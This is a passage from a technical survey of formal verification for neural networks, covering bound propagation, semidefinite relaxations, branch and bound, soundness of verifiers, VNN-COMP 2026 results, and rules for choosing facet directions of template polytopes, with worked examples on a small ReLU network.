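For an undecided ReLU, the upper line is the one from the linear program. The lower line can be v = αz for any α between 0 and 1, because v is at least 0 and at least z. Along (1, 1), both weights in the small network are positive, so the bound uses only upper lines and the offset is again 3. Along (-1, -1), both weights are negative, so the bound uses only lower lines. With the same α for both neurons, it is -αs - αt = -2αx₁, which is at most 2α. The true maximum is 0, so α = 0 gives the exact offset, while α = 1 gives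 an offset of 2.

CROWN sets these slopes by a fixed rule. α-CROWN improves them by gradient steps, and it can stop after any number of steps because every α in the range gives a valid bound. It cannot improve the bound of 3 along (1, 1), because that bound uses no lower line. No other method that relaxes one ReLU at a time with linear constraints can improve it either, because the two upper lines are already the lowest that hold for each neuron alone.

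The method extends beyond ReLU layers. Li and colleagues describe it for any function built from elementary operations with known linear bounds, such as sines and products. An engineer can therefore combine the controller and a model of the machine into one function and bound the next state along c directly.

### Semidefinite programming with quadratic constraints

Quadratic inequalities can express relations between a neuron's input z and output v that linear ones cannot. The inequalities v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and v(z - v) ≥ 0 describe the ReLU exactly. The first two make the product v(z - v) zero or negative, and the third makes it zero or positive, so the product is zero and v is 0 or z.

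Let ξ be the vector that stacks the input x, all hidden outputs and the number 1. Each constraint then has the form ξᵀMξ ≥ 0 for some symmetric matrix M. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas built a bounding method on this, and Khalife and colleagues restate it for one facet at a time. For a fixed direction c, the offset is the solution of

minimise d subject to M_x + M_σ + E_yᵀ S(c, d) E_y ⪯ 0.

M_x is a weighted sum of the input set's constraint matrices, and M_σ is a weighted sum of the activations' constraint matrices. The solver chooses the nonnegative weights, or multipliers, together with d. E_y extracts (y, 1) from ξ. S(c, d) has the blocks 0 and c in its top row and cᵀ and -2d in its bottom row. For a matrix M, M ⪯ 0 means that vᵀMv ≤ 0 for every vector v.

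To prove that d is valid, we take any allowed input x and multiply the inequality by ξᵀ on the left and ξ on the right. The first two terms are nonnegative because the constraints hold, so the third, 2(c·y - d), is at most zero, and therefore c·y ≤ d.

Any multipliers that satisfy the inequality prove that some offset is a valid bound, and the solver minimizes that offset. The minimum can still exceed the true maximum, because a valid bound may have no such multipliers. In the small network, with the input box written as x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1, the minimum along (1, 1) is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. A short calculation by hand gives the same bound. Let p = y₁ + y₂ and q = y₁ - y₂. Adding the ReLU conditions y₁² = s·y₁ and y₂² = t·y₂ gives (p² + q²)/2 = x₁p + x₂q. Since x₁p ≤ p and x₂q ≤ (1 + q²)/2, we get p² - 2p - 1 ≤ 0, so p is at most 1 + √2.

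The semidefinite program removes more than half of the linear relaxation's excess. The remainder comes from treating the neurons separately, so Khalife and colleagues add constraints that link them, such as (y₁ - s)(y₂ - t) ≥ 0, which holds because neither factor is negative. With all such constraints for its two neurons, the small network's offset falls to 4/√3, about 2.31. In larger networks, they add the constraints only within small blocks of neurons, because imposing them on all the neurons at once would take too much computation.

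For tanh, Khalife and colleagues construct the quadratic constraints by computer. They fit candidate inequalities to sample points of the curve, then prove each one over a polynomial approximation of tanh, widened by the approximation's known error. The resulting nine inequalities are proven only for inputs from -20 to 20, so before applying them to a neuron, one has to check that its input limits l and u fall within that range.

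Each direction needs its own semidefinite program, and the size of the matrix grows with the total number of neurons. This relaxation therefore takes more computation than the others described here.

### Branch and bound over neurons or inputs

If a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. The largest of these bounds is a valid offset whenever the splitting stops, because every input belongs to some case. Splitting on a neuron's sign removes that neuron's relaxation. For the small network along (1, 1), the cases are as follows.

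| Case | Upper bound on y₁ + y₂ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | (s + t)/2 + 2 | 3 |
| s ≥ 0 | s + t/2 + 1 | 3 |
| s ≤ 0 | t/2 + 1 | 2 |
| s ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0 | s + t | 2 |
| s ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0 | s | 2 |

Splitting only the first neuron leaves the offset at 3, because in the case s ≥ 0 the input (1, 1) has s = 2 and t = 0, and the second neuron's line still allows y₂ = 1. Splitting the second neuron as well lowers the offset to 2. The case s ≤ 0 needs no further split, because the sum cannot exceed 2 in that case and the input (1, 1) already produces a sum of 2.

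α,β-CROWN combines such splits with bound propagation. The β in its name stands for multipliers that bring the case's conditions into the backward pass. In the case s ≥ 0, adding βs with β ≥ 0 to the upper bound can only raise it there, so the bound stays valid, and the verifier picks the β that makes the largest value as small as possible. A ReLU network has finitely many sign patterns, so splitting on neurons ends with the true maximum if time allows.

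Splitting the input box works for any activation function, but in general it only approaches the maximum. If the small network's box is cut into squares of side w, where w is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, linear bounds give an offset of 2 + w/2. The excess comes from the squares at the corners (1, 1) and (1, -1), each of which contains a kink. If the verifier keeps quartering only the squares at those corners, it needs 53 bounds to bring the offset within 0.01 of the true maximum, whereas splitting on neurons gave the exact value with five.

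Splitting the inputs can work better than splitting on neurons when a network has few inputs and many neurons. The networks in ACAS Xu, a standard set for aircraft collision avoidance, each have five inputs and 300 neurons, and verifiers usually split the inputs. Classifiers that take thousands of pixels as input require splitting on neurons instead.

#### Lipschitz and second-derivative bounds

Small input pieces also allow a simpler bound. If L is a Lipschitz constant of c·f and every point of a piece is within ε of its centre, then c·f on that piece is at most its value at the centre plus Lε (Sharifi and Fazlyab). ReachLipBnB, a 2022 method, uses such bounds in a branch-and-bound search over inputs.

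A smaller L gives a tighter bound. The smallest valid constant is hard to compute, while the product of the layers' norms is easy to compute but loose. Sharifi and Fazlyab subtract a linear part from each activation before taking norms. For a ReLU, this means writing max(0, z) as z/2 + |z|/2. If W is the first layer's weight matrix and r is the row of output weights, the constant becomes half the norm of rW plus half the product of the norms of r and W. In the small network, with distances measured by the largest coordinate, the centre (0, 0) has output 0 and ε is 1, so the offset equals L. The product of norms gives 4, the improved formula gives 3, and the smallest valid constant gives 2, which is exact in this example.

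For smooth activations such as tanh, Sharifi and Fazlyab went further in 2024 and bounded the second derivatives as well. If no second derivative of J = c·f exceeds the matrix M anywhere in the piece, then for any point y in the piece

J(x) ≤ J(y) + ∇J(y)·(x - y) + ½(x - y)ᵀM(x - y).

This bound uses the network's actual slope at y, whereas CROWN's lines need not match the network's slope anywhere. Its excess over the true maximum shrinks with the square of the piece's width, while the Lipschitz bound's excess usually shrinks only in proportion to the width. For tanh(x), with L = 1 and a largest second derivative of about 0.77, the Lipschitz bound on the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 exceeds the true maximum by 0.025 and the second-derivative bound exceeds it by 0.0076. Halving the interval around 0.5 reduces these to 0.012 and 0.0019. The method does not apply to ReLU networks, because their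 slope jumps at the kinks.

### Using constraints to shrink each case

Many cases in a branch-and-bound run differ only slightly from the case they were split from, but tighter bounds on the hidden neurons would settle them much sooner. Recomputing those bounds for every case is slow. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing verifiers therefore compute them once at the start and keep them. Clip-and-Verify updates the bounds with little computation, using linear constraints that bound propagation has already produced, and is now part of α,β-CROWN.

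As an example of one such update, suppose the query is whether y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.5 in the small network. The first backward pass gives the bound x₁ + 2, which exceeds 2.5 at x₁ = 1 but proves the query wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5, so only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.5 remain. On that smaller box, s and t range from -0.5 to 2, the upper lines become 0.8(s + 0.5) and 0.8(t + 0.5), and the new bound is 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proves the query without splitting anything. In this network, repeating the step proves any threshold above 2.

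Zhou and colleagues' relaxed clipping uses a constraint to tighten the limits on each input in a box. To find an input's new limit, it sets all other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to meet, then solves for the remaining one. Their second variant, complete clipping, leaves the box unchanged and tightens a hidden neuron's limits directly, by maximising or minimising the neuron's linear bound over the part of the box that satisfies the constraint. With one constraint, this requires choosing a single multiplier, which can be done exactly by sorting. With several, the method improves one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver that they stopped after ten iterations, and the bounds were about equally accurate.

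Complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% on a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, from 142 million to 5.3 million, and by 79% on ACAS Xu. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, it halved the number of cases but increased the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping reduced the time to about 1,170 seconds. Complete clipping helps most on hard problems. For one stability property of a simulated quadrotor, only complete clipping finished within three days.

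### What many directions can share

The limits l and u on the hidden neurons depend on the network and the input set but not on c, so they need to be computed only once for all directions. An ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons has 600 such limits, compared with one bound per direction at the output. If plain bound propagation is enough, bounding 20 directions therefore takes little more computation than bounding one. Reusing the limits also makes it worthwhile to put more computation into them. Khalife and colleagues enclose each hidden layer in its own template polytope, compute the offsets with semidefinite programs, and derive the next layer's limits from the polytope by linear programming. They note that these limits stay valid in every case of a later branch-and-bound run, since each case covers only part of the original input set.

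If the directions are the rows of a matrix C, propagating C backward instead of a single row gives all the offsets in one pass. Li and colleagues report that a GPU can process tens of thousands of cases in one batch, which is enough for 1,000 pieces of the input set with 20 directions each.

Outputs that the solver finds while maximising along one direction can also be reused for the others. The input that attains the maximum has an output y in the network's output set, so c·y is a lower bound on the maximum along any other direction c.

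The optimised parts of the computation have to be redone for each direction, because the best slopes α, the multipliers of the semidefinite program and the search of a mixed-integer solver all differ between directions. A common set of cases is valid for all directions, but it may include splits that some directions don't need. In the small network, (1, 1) needs both splits, whereas (1, 0) gets its exact offset of 2 without any, since s/2 + 1 never exceeds 2. The direction (-1, -1) needs only the right α.

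Some clipping constraints must not be shared between directions. Zhou and colleagues pool constraints from several output conditions, which is sound if a counterexample has to violate all of them. But each facet's bound must hold on its own, and an input that cannot violate one bound may be the worst case for another. In the example above, the verifier could drop every input with x₁ < 0.5 for the query along (1, 1). On the remaining inputs, y₁ + y₂ ≥ s + t = 2x₁ ≥ 1. Reusing the smaller box for the direction (-1, -1) would therefore give an incorrect offset of -1 and cut off the output (0, 0).

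### Where verifiers stood in 2026

The best public comparison is an annual competition, whose latest results appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. In each instance, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit.

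| Tool | Instances solved | Properties proved | Score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 665.3 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. SuperSimple shows how much the second part matters. It is a deliberately minimal tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, and it proved 544 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. On ACAS Xu it proved 54, and α,β-CROWN proved all 139 that hold. Mixed-integer programming survives as a component: α,β-CROWN uses it on smaller networks, with limits from α-CROWN. (Vibecheck, which came second, was new code that its developers had an AI coding assistant write over two months.)

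Some instances are still hard to solve. On 60 robustness queries, many of them chosen because α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out on them, the best result was 38 solved.

Solving a verification query is easier than computing a tight offset. Competition properties have fixed thresholds, and a true property often holds with a margin. Computing an exact offset requires proving c·y ≤ h(c), which leaves no margin because h(c) is the maximum of c·y over the output set. Bisection queries get harder as they approach that maximum, so the share of competition instances a verifier solves probably overstates how often it can compute exact offsets.

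### When a bound is wrong

An offset below the true maximum makes the polytope invalid, and the other facets cannot compensate. If a verifier returned 1.9 instead of 2 along (1, 1), the small network's polytope would exclude the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) and nearby outputs. With 20 directions, this error could occur in any of them. In a feedback loop, the next step's input set would also omit the excluded states.

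Rounding can cause such an error even if the verifier's mathematics is right. Suppose the small network's inputs satisfy |x₁| ≤ 0.1 and |x₂| ≤ 0.2. Then y₁ is at most 0.3 in exact arithmetic, but standard 64-bit arithmetic computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so the program can produce an output outside the proven half-space. Adding a margin to each offset prevents this if the margin covers the rounding errors of both the network and the verifier.

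For a semidefinite program, the margin needed to cover the solver's error can be calculated. Solvers satisfy the matrix inequality only approximately, so the largest eigenvalue may be a small positive number δ instead of zero or less. The proof then gives 2(c·y - d) ≤ δ|ξ|², and raising the offset d by δ|ξ|²/2 makes the bound valid again, as long as the multipliers are nonnegative. In the small network on its original box, |ξ|² is at most 11, so the correction is 5.5δ. One of the competition's tools, PyRAT, is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

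Programming errors are harder to bound. Two of the 2026 benchmarks test for them. One encodes logic formulas as ReLU networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so the right verdict is known by construction. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples deliberately placed where standard searches have trouble finding them. On the logic formulas, SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA, a zonotope-based tool, received one. On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, received one, its only penalty in the regular track.

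These counts do not directly measure the risk for polytopes, because Ladner and colleagues count false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples, and only false proofs can make an offset too low. Agate had the most penalties, 955, and its developer reports a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

False proofs can also go unnoticed. The right answer is unknown on most benchmarks, so a tool is penalised for a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and declares a property proved if it finds no violation, a method its own description calls unsound. It still received credit for 204 proved properties and only two penalties. Most of its verdicts may well be right, but none of them could justify an offset, because the search can miss a violation.

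Sampling is still useful for checking real proofs. If any output of the network lies outside the polytope, at least one offset is wrong. Running the small network on the corner (1, 1) would be enough to catch the offset of 1.9. ACT, another competitor, has a similar built-in check that compares sampled runs with the verifier's intermediate bounds. Finding no violations does not prove that the bounds are correct. That would take a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition.

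## Rules for choosing the directions

A verifier bounds the output only along the directions it is given, so these must be chosen before the first query. The simplest lists of directions are the same for every network. Others are based on the requirement being verified, sampled outputs, failed proofs or the network's weights.

Fixed directions came to neural networks from program analysis, by way of hybrid systems. In program analysis, the enclosed points are the possible values of a program's variables. *Abstract Acceleration of General Linear Loops* (2013) explains that some basic operations on general polyhedra require a lot of computation, which led to domains with fixed directions. The drawback is that an analysis with fixed directions finds only relations whose directions were chosen in advance. In an example from *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Template Numerical Constraints* (2010),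 a program's variables always satisfy 2x = y. An analysis with general polyhedra finds this relation without being given a direction, but one with fixed directions needs 2x - y among them. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies polyhedra with fixed directions to systems that a neural network controls.

### Lists that ignore the network

Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. For a network with n outputs, the 2n axis directions eᵢ and -eᵢ give a box. *TTT* (2024) encloses the states of a neural feedback loop this way, using mixed-integer programming to compute the minimum and maximum of each state variable.

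The octagonal list adds the four directions ±eᵢ ± eⱼ for each pair of outputs, which bound their sum and their difference. There are n(n - 1)/2 pairs, so the list has 2n(n - 1) + 2n = 2n² directions. For the small network, the list has eight directions, including the three facet normals of the triangle, so it encloses that output set exactly.

For a closer fit in one plane, we can space directions evenly around a circle. Khalife and colleagues did this for an aircraft controller with four outputs, using 180 directions in the plane of y₁ and y₂ and 180 in the plane of y₃ and y₄, spaced 2 degrees apart in each plane. These directions can't capture relations between the two pairs of outputs. If y₁ is large only when y₃ is small, for example, the polytope still includes points where both are large.

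| List | 2 outputs | 5 outputs | 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis directions | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Octagonal directions, including the axes | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| 180 directions in the plane of every pair | 180 | 1,770 | 7,940 |

A fixed list of directions can give a loose enclosure even after a single linear layer. The first layer of the small network rotates the input box by 45 degrees and stretches it into the diamond of area 8. The smallest axis-aligned box around that diamond has area 16.

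### Directions taken from the requirement

If the only requirement is a linear inequality a·y ≤ b, one query along the direction a is enough. For example, one standard ACAS Xu property requires y₁ ≤ 1500, so it needs only the direction (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), not all 50 octagonal directions for five outputs.

A classifier has one output, or score, per class and picks the class with the highest score. It is robust on an input set if the true class l has the highest score throughout the set, which means yᵢ - yₗ < 0 for every i ≠ l. The directions are therefore eᵢ - eₗ, one for each wrong class, so ten classes give nine directions. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) combines them into one mixed-integer problem, which maximises the largest of these differences and checks that the result is negative.

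A box can fail to prove robustness because it bounds each score separately. Suppose the true class scores x + 0.5 and the other class scores x, for x between 0 and 1. The box lets the scores range over [0.5, 1.5] and [0, 1], so it allows the other class to score higher. If the other class's score minus the true class's score is used as a facet direction, the exact offset is -0.5, which proves that the other class never wins. Score differences alone enclose an unbounded region, because adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged. This doesn't affect the robustness proof, since the classifier's choice doesn't change either.

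Two other ACAS Xu properties require that y₁ is never the smallest output, so for each input at least one of y₂ to y₅ must be at most y₁, though which one can vary. Khalife and colleagues prove this by finding nonnegative weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the differences yᵢ - y₁ is never positive. If every difference were positive, the sum would be too. For example, if the outputs are y₁ = 0, y₂ = x and y₃ = -x, for x in [-1, 1], the directions for y₂ - y₁ and y₃ - y₁ both need offsets of at least 1, so these bounds don't prove the property. But the two differences always sum to 0, so the direction (-2, 1, 1) proves it.

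Here, solving the semidefinite program gives the weights, which determine the direction. Suitable weights exist exactly when the convex hull of the outputs does not intersect the unsafe region, but the relaxation may be too loose to find them. If the program fails on the whole input set, Khalife and colleagues split the set and try again on each part.

For control loops, *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes both ways of checking a requirement. The first computes the enclosing sets and compares them with the goal and the obstacles. The second appends the requirement to the system as extra layers and checks it directly. This avoids computing facets the requirement doesn't need, but the verifier must run again for each new requirement. The full polytope is worth computing if the requirements are numerous or not yet known, or if the set becomes the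 input of another analysis. The list of directions can include both general ones and ones taken from known requirements.

### Directions from sampled outputs

Running the network on sample inputs is quick and shows roughly how its outputs spread. Principal component analysis turns these sampled outputs into directions by subtracting their mean, computing their covariance matrix, and taking its eigenvectors. The first eigenvector points along the greatest variance, the second along the greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. For an n-dimensional output, the eigenvectors and their negatives give 2n facet directions, and the resulting polytope is a rotated box. *Efficient Representation and Computation of Reachable Sets for Hybrid Systems* (Stursberg and Krogh, 2003) introduced these boxes as oriented rectangular hulls.

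Aligning a box with the principal components of a set of points can make it larger than the box with axis directions. Ábrahám (2010), in *Modeling and analysis of hybrid systems*, works through the covariance of eight points: (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 2), (2, 1), (4, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 3). Its eigenvectors lie along (2, 1) and (-1, 2). The rectangle with these directions has an area of 13.2, whereas the box with axis directions has an area of 12. This can happen because the principal components depend on all the points, including those inside the box that don't affect its area.

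For the small network, the outputs at the four corners of the input box have the principal directions (1, -1) and (1, 1). With exact offsets, these directions give a rotated rectangle of area 4, the same area as the axis-aligned square, but the two shapes extend beyond the output set in different places. Their intersection is the triangular output set itself, so using both lists of directions gives an exact enclosure, although each list alone gives twice the necessary area.

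A fixed list of directions works less well in a feedback loop, where the set changes shape at every step. Kim, Bak and Duggirala (2021), in *Automatic Dynamic Parallelotope Bundles for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, argue that even an expert may not know good directions in advance, so they generate new ones at each step. Their method takes corners of the current polytope that lie farthest along its directions, runs them through the system, and uses the principal components of the results as new directions. It also fits a linear map A to the same points by least squares and multiplies the old directions by A⁻¹. If the system were linear, with next state Ax, the set Tx ≤ c would become exactly TA⁻¹x ≤ c.

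Kim and colleagues can also keep the directions from the previous L steps, because extra directions may fit an irregular set better. Each step contributes two rotated or slanted boxes with 2n facets each, so the list has up to 4n(L + 1) directions. For n = 5 state variables and L = 4, the maximum is 100 directions, twice the octagonal count.

### Directions from failed proofs

If a polytope overlaps an unsafe region only at points the network can't produce, the overlap is a spurious counterexample, and adding a facet may remove it. *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Template Numerical Constraints* suggested in 2010 that such counterexamples might help find directions. *Counterexample-guided Refinement of Template Polyhedra* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a complete procedure for a class of hybrid systems.

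Their procedure starts with any list of directions, even an empty one, and looks for a path from the initial states to an unsafe region. If the real system cannot follow that path, convex optimisation finds a chain of half-spaces that proves it. The first half-space contains all the states in the first stage of the path. The second contains everything that the next stage can reach from the first half-space, and so on. The last half-space does not meet the entrance to the unsafe region. The procedure then adds each half-space's direction to the list for its stage.

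The new directions permanently rule out this path, whatever other directions are on the lists. With exact offsets, the polytope at the first stage lies inside the first half-space, so the polytope at the second stage lies inside the second half-space, and so on to the end of the path. In a two-variable example, the octagonal directions are not enough to prove that the system is safe, but two rounds of added directions are.

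Bogomolov and colleagues prove that when the constraints on the system are convex, a suitable chain exists for every path the system can't follow, apart from some degenerate cases. A ReLU network maps convex sets to convex sets while its pattern of active neurons stays fixed, because it is then linear. Over a whole input set the pattern can change, and a spurious counterexample may then lie inside the convex hull of the outputs, like the point (0, 1) between the arms of the V. Only splitting the input set can remove such a counterexample.

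A verifier and a few sampled outputs of the network are enough to search for a useful direction. Let p be an unwanted point in the polytope, and let q be the point nearest to p in the convex hull of the sampled outputs. The candidate direction is c = p - q. If the proven offset is below c·p, the new half-space removes p. If the exact maximum is at least c·p, the maximising input gives an output outside the sampled hull. Adding that output to the samples gives a larger hull and a new q, and the search repeats. If p ends up inside the sampled hull, no direction can remove it. In the small network, the point of the sampled hull nearest to the square's corner (2, 2) is (1, 1), so the first candidate is c = (1, 1). Its offset is 2, which is below c·p = 4, so the new half-space removes the corner.

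The semidefinite program can optimise the direction c together with the offset d, because its matrix inequality is linear in both. For a given point p, it maximises c·p - d while keeping the length of c at most 1, which is still a convex problem. For the corner (2, 2), the best direction is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The proven offset is about 1.71 and the corner lies at about 2.83 along this direction, so the new facet passes 1.12 inside the corner.

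The weights that Khalife and colleagues (2026) optimise for the ACAS Xu properties are an example of this, specific to one requirement. For a general enclosure, their paper still leaves the user to choose the facet normals.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* also adds half-spaces after failed proofs. It tries to prove a property for a whole box of values inside the network, so that later proofs can reuse the result. When the verifier finds a counterexample in the box, it cuts the counterexample off with a half-space and tries again on what remains. These half-spaces are chosen to exclude values, so they could not serve as facets of an enclosure.

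### Directions from the network's weights

Entesari and Fazlyab derive the directions from the network's weights, without using samples or failed proofs. Their rule uses the pseudoinverse of a weight matrix W, written W†, which replaces the inverse when W has none. W†y is the shortest of the vectors x that bring Wx as close as possible to y. The rule carries a matrix C, whose rows are the directions, through the network as follows.

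1. Start with the facet directions of the input set. For a box, these are the axis directions.
2. For an affine layer y = Wx + b, replace C with CW†. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, also add u and -u for each vector u in a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the output directions the layer cannot reach.
3. For a ReLU layer with n neurons, keep all the directions and add -e₁, …, -eₙ, because no output of a ReLU is negative.
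4. After the last layer, compare the directions in pairs. If the cosine of the angle between two of them exceeds a threshold, drop one. In their 2022 experiments the threshold was 0.98, an angle of about 11.5 degrees.

The reason for step 2 is clearest when W is invertible. Then x = W⁻¹(y - b), so the input condition Cx ≤ d is the same as CW⁻¹y ≤ d + CW⁻¹b. The rows of CW⁻¹ are therefore the facet directions of the layer's output set.

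In the small network, W has rows (1, 1) and (1, -1), and its inverse is W/2. Multiplying the axis directions by W/2 gives ±(0.5, 0.5) and ±(0.5, -0.5). A direction's length doesn't affect its half-space, because the offset scales with it, so these are equivalent to ±(1, 1) and ±(1, -1), the four facet normals of the diamond. The ReLU layer adds (-1, 0) and (0, -1). All six directions are at least 45 degrees apart, so step 4 keeps them all.

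| Direction | Exact offset after the ReLU layer |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 |
| (-1, -1) | 0 |
| (1, -1) | 2 |
| (-1, 1) | 2 |
| (-1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, -1) | 0 |

The first direction and the last two define the triangle, and the bounds in the other three directions touch it at a corner or along a side without cutting anything off. The polytope equals the output set, but finding it takes six queries when three would be enough.

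#### When the affine step is exact

Step 2 finds every facet direction if W has full column rank, so that no two inputs give the same output. Invertible square matrices and most layers that widen meet this condition. For example, when a layer widens from two dimensions to three, its outputs lie in a plane. The added directions u and -u, with equal and opposite offsets, confine the polytope to that plane, and the directions in CW† bound it within the plane.

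Step 2 is a heuristic when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. Such a layer maps many inputs to the same output, so its output set is in effect a projection of its input set, and the projection's facets can have normals that are not among the rows of CW†. Entesari and Fazlyab note that exact methods for computing these normals exist but typically take doubly exponential time.

For example, suppose a layer maps three inputs in [-1, 1] to y₁ = x₁ + x₃ and y₂ = x₂ + x₃. Its output set is a hexagon of area 12 with facet normals ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1) and ±(1, -1). Step 2 gives ±(2, -1), ±(-1, 2) and ±(1, 1), none of which is a facet normal. With exact offsets, these six directions enclose an area of 16. The four axis directions also enclose an area of 16, and all ten directions together reduce it to about 13.3.

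The ReLU step can also miss a facet, so the exact result in the original network was partly luck. If we change the second output of the small network to y₂ = max(0, x₁ - x₂ - 1), the rule gives the same six directions, because it ignores the added constants. The convex hull of the outputs is now the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), which has area 1. Its slanted side has the normal (1, 2), which is not among the six directions, and they enclose an area of 1.75. Adding the axis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reduces this to 1.5.

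#### Boundedness and the number of directions

Entesari and Fazlyab prove that their rule yields a bounded polytope if the input set is bounded and every weight matrix has full rank. Suppose the list after an affine layer left the polytope unbounded. Then some nonzero vector v would have a dot product of zero or less with every direction on the list. In particular, c·(W†v) ≤ 0 for every direction c on the previous list. The previous polytope is bounded, so W†v must be zero. If the layer does not widen, full rank implies v = 0, a contradiction. If it widens, v must be a combination of the added vectors u. Both u and -u are on the list, so u·v = 0 for each u, and again v = 0. A ReLU layer only adds directions, which cannot make a bounded polytope unbounded.

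The proof does not cover step 4, which can leave the region unbounded. For example, the directions (1, 20), (-1, 20) and (0, -1) enclose a bounded region in the plane. The cosine between the first two is 0.995, so step 4 drops one of them, and the remaining two directions can't bound a region. Adding the axis directions after step 4 prevents this, as does repeating the linear feasibility check for boundedness.

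Step 4 can also drop an exact facet normal and keep its neighbour. If it replaces the normal of a rectangle's top side with a direction 11.5 degrees away, the top of the enclosure slopes up from one corner and passes above the other by about a fifth of the rectangle's width. However, the threshold also limits the list to at most 31 directions in the plane.

Without step 4, the list of directions grows with the size of the network. Each ReLU layer adds one direction per neuron, and each widening layer adds two per extra dimension. Entesari and Fazlyab's printed formula includes only one per extra dimension, although their rule adds both u and -u. Their controller for a simulated quadrotor has six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs. The input box supplies 12 directions, the widening from 6 to 32 adds 52, and the two ReLU layers add 64, so 128 directions are used to bound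 a three-dimensional output set.

In a feedback loop, the next state is Ax + Bf(x) + e, where f is the controller, A and B are matrices and e is a constant vector. This expression can be written as one ReLU network, but Entesari and Fazlyab found that the rule worked better when they applied it to Ax and Bf(x) separately and combined the two lists of directions. In two dimensions, we can expect a good fit because adding every point of one convex polygon to every point of another gives a polygon whose edges are each parallel to an edge of one of the two. The combined list therefore fits this sum if each separate list fits its own polygon. The true set of next states can still be smaller than this sum, because both terms depend on the same x. If neither A nor B has full rank, Entesari and Fazlyab add the axis directions to keep the polytope bounded.

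#### Directions for the next layer

For template polytopes around hidden layers, Khalife and colleagues propose using the axis directions and the right-singular vectors of the next layer's weight matrix that have the largest singular values. These singular vectors are the perpendicular unit vectors that the matrix stretches most. If the matrix stretches one of them by a factor of 8, extending the polytope 0.1 too far in that direction leads to an error of 0.8 after the matrix is applied, so tightening the polytope in these directions helps most. Entesari and Fazlyab's rule instead uses the weights of the layers that produced the set.

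The experiments on the ACAS Xu networks, whose hidden layers have 50 neurons each, used the axis directions and 25 singular vectors per layer. The octagonal list for 50 neurons has 5,000 directions. At the sixth layer, the solver took an average of 14.2 seconds per direction, so running all 5,000 one after another would take almost 20 hours.

### Why a bad direction is safe

The proof that a template polytope contains the output set works for any list of directions. A direction therefore gives a valid half-space once the verifier has bounded it, even if it came from unrepresentative samples, a poorly fitted linear map or a guess. A badly chosen direction wastes a query and may leave the polytope looser than a better one would have, but it cannot exclude an output. Adding a direction never enlarges the polytope, and removing one may loosen it but keeps it valid.

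This freedom does not extend to the offsets. In the layer that produced the hexagon, the input condition x₃ ≤ 1 gives the direction (1, 1)/3. If the layer were invertible, the old offset of 1 would still be valid after adjusting for b, which is zero here. But the layer is not invertible, and reusing the offset would give y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3, which excludes (2, 2), the output for the input (1, 1, 1). Entesari and Fazlyab avoid this error by using their branch and bound method to compute the offsets for the whole network.

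Each direction in the polytope must also be exactly the one that the verifier bounded. If a program rounds a direction afterwards, the offset may be slightly too low for the rounded version. Rounding before running the verifier avoids this problem. The code that proposes directions then needs no verification of its own, and could even be an untested machine-learning model.

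## Experiments that vary the directions

Every list of directions gives a valid polytope, so an experiment that compares lists has to measure how closely each polytope fits and how much computation it takes. The hard part is changing the list while keeping everything else in the experiment the same.

### More facets with the same relaxation

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, changed only the number of facets. They used a double integrator, a standard test model whose state is a position p and a velocity v. A neural network chooses an acceleration u, and one step later the position is p + v + u/2 and the velocity is v + u.

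The ReachLP method uses CROWN to bound u by linear functions of the current state. For each facet direction, these bounds give a linear upper bound on how far the next state extends in that direction. A linear program maximises this upper bound over the current polytope to give the facet's offset.

Everett and colleagues enclosed the states in a box with 4 facets, then in polytopes with 8 and 35 facets. The enclosing sets shrank as the number of facets grew, and the run time grew linearly. CROWN runs once per step regardless of the number of facets, but each facet needs its own linear program.

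Boxes also allow faster computation, because a simple formula replaces the linear program when the current set is a box. In a separate timing test over five steps, the formula took 0.017 seconds and the linear-programming solver took 0.229 seconds to compute the same sets.

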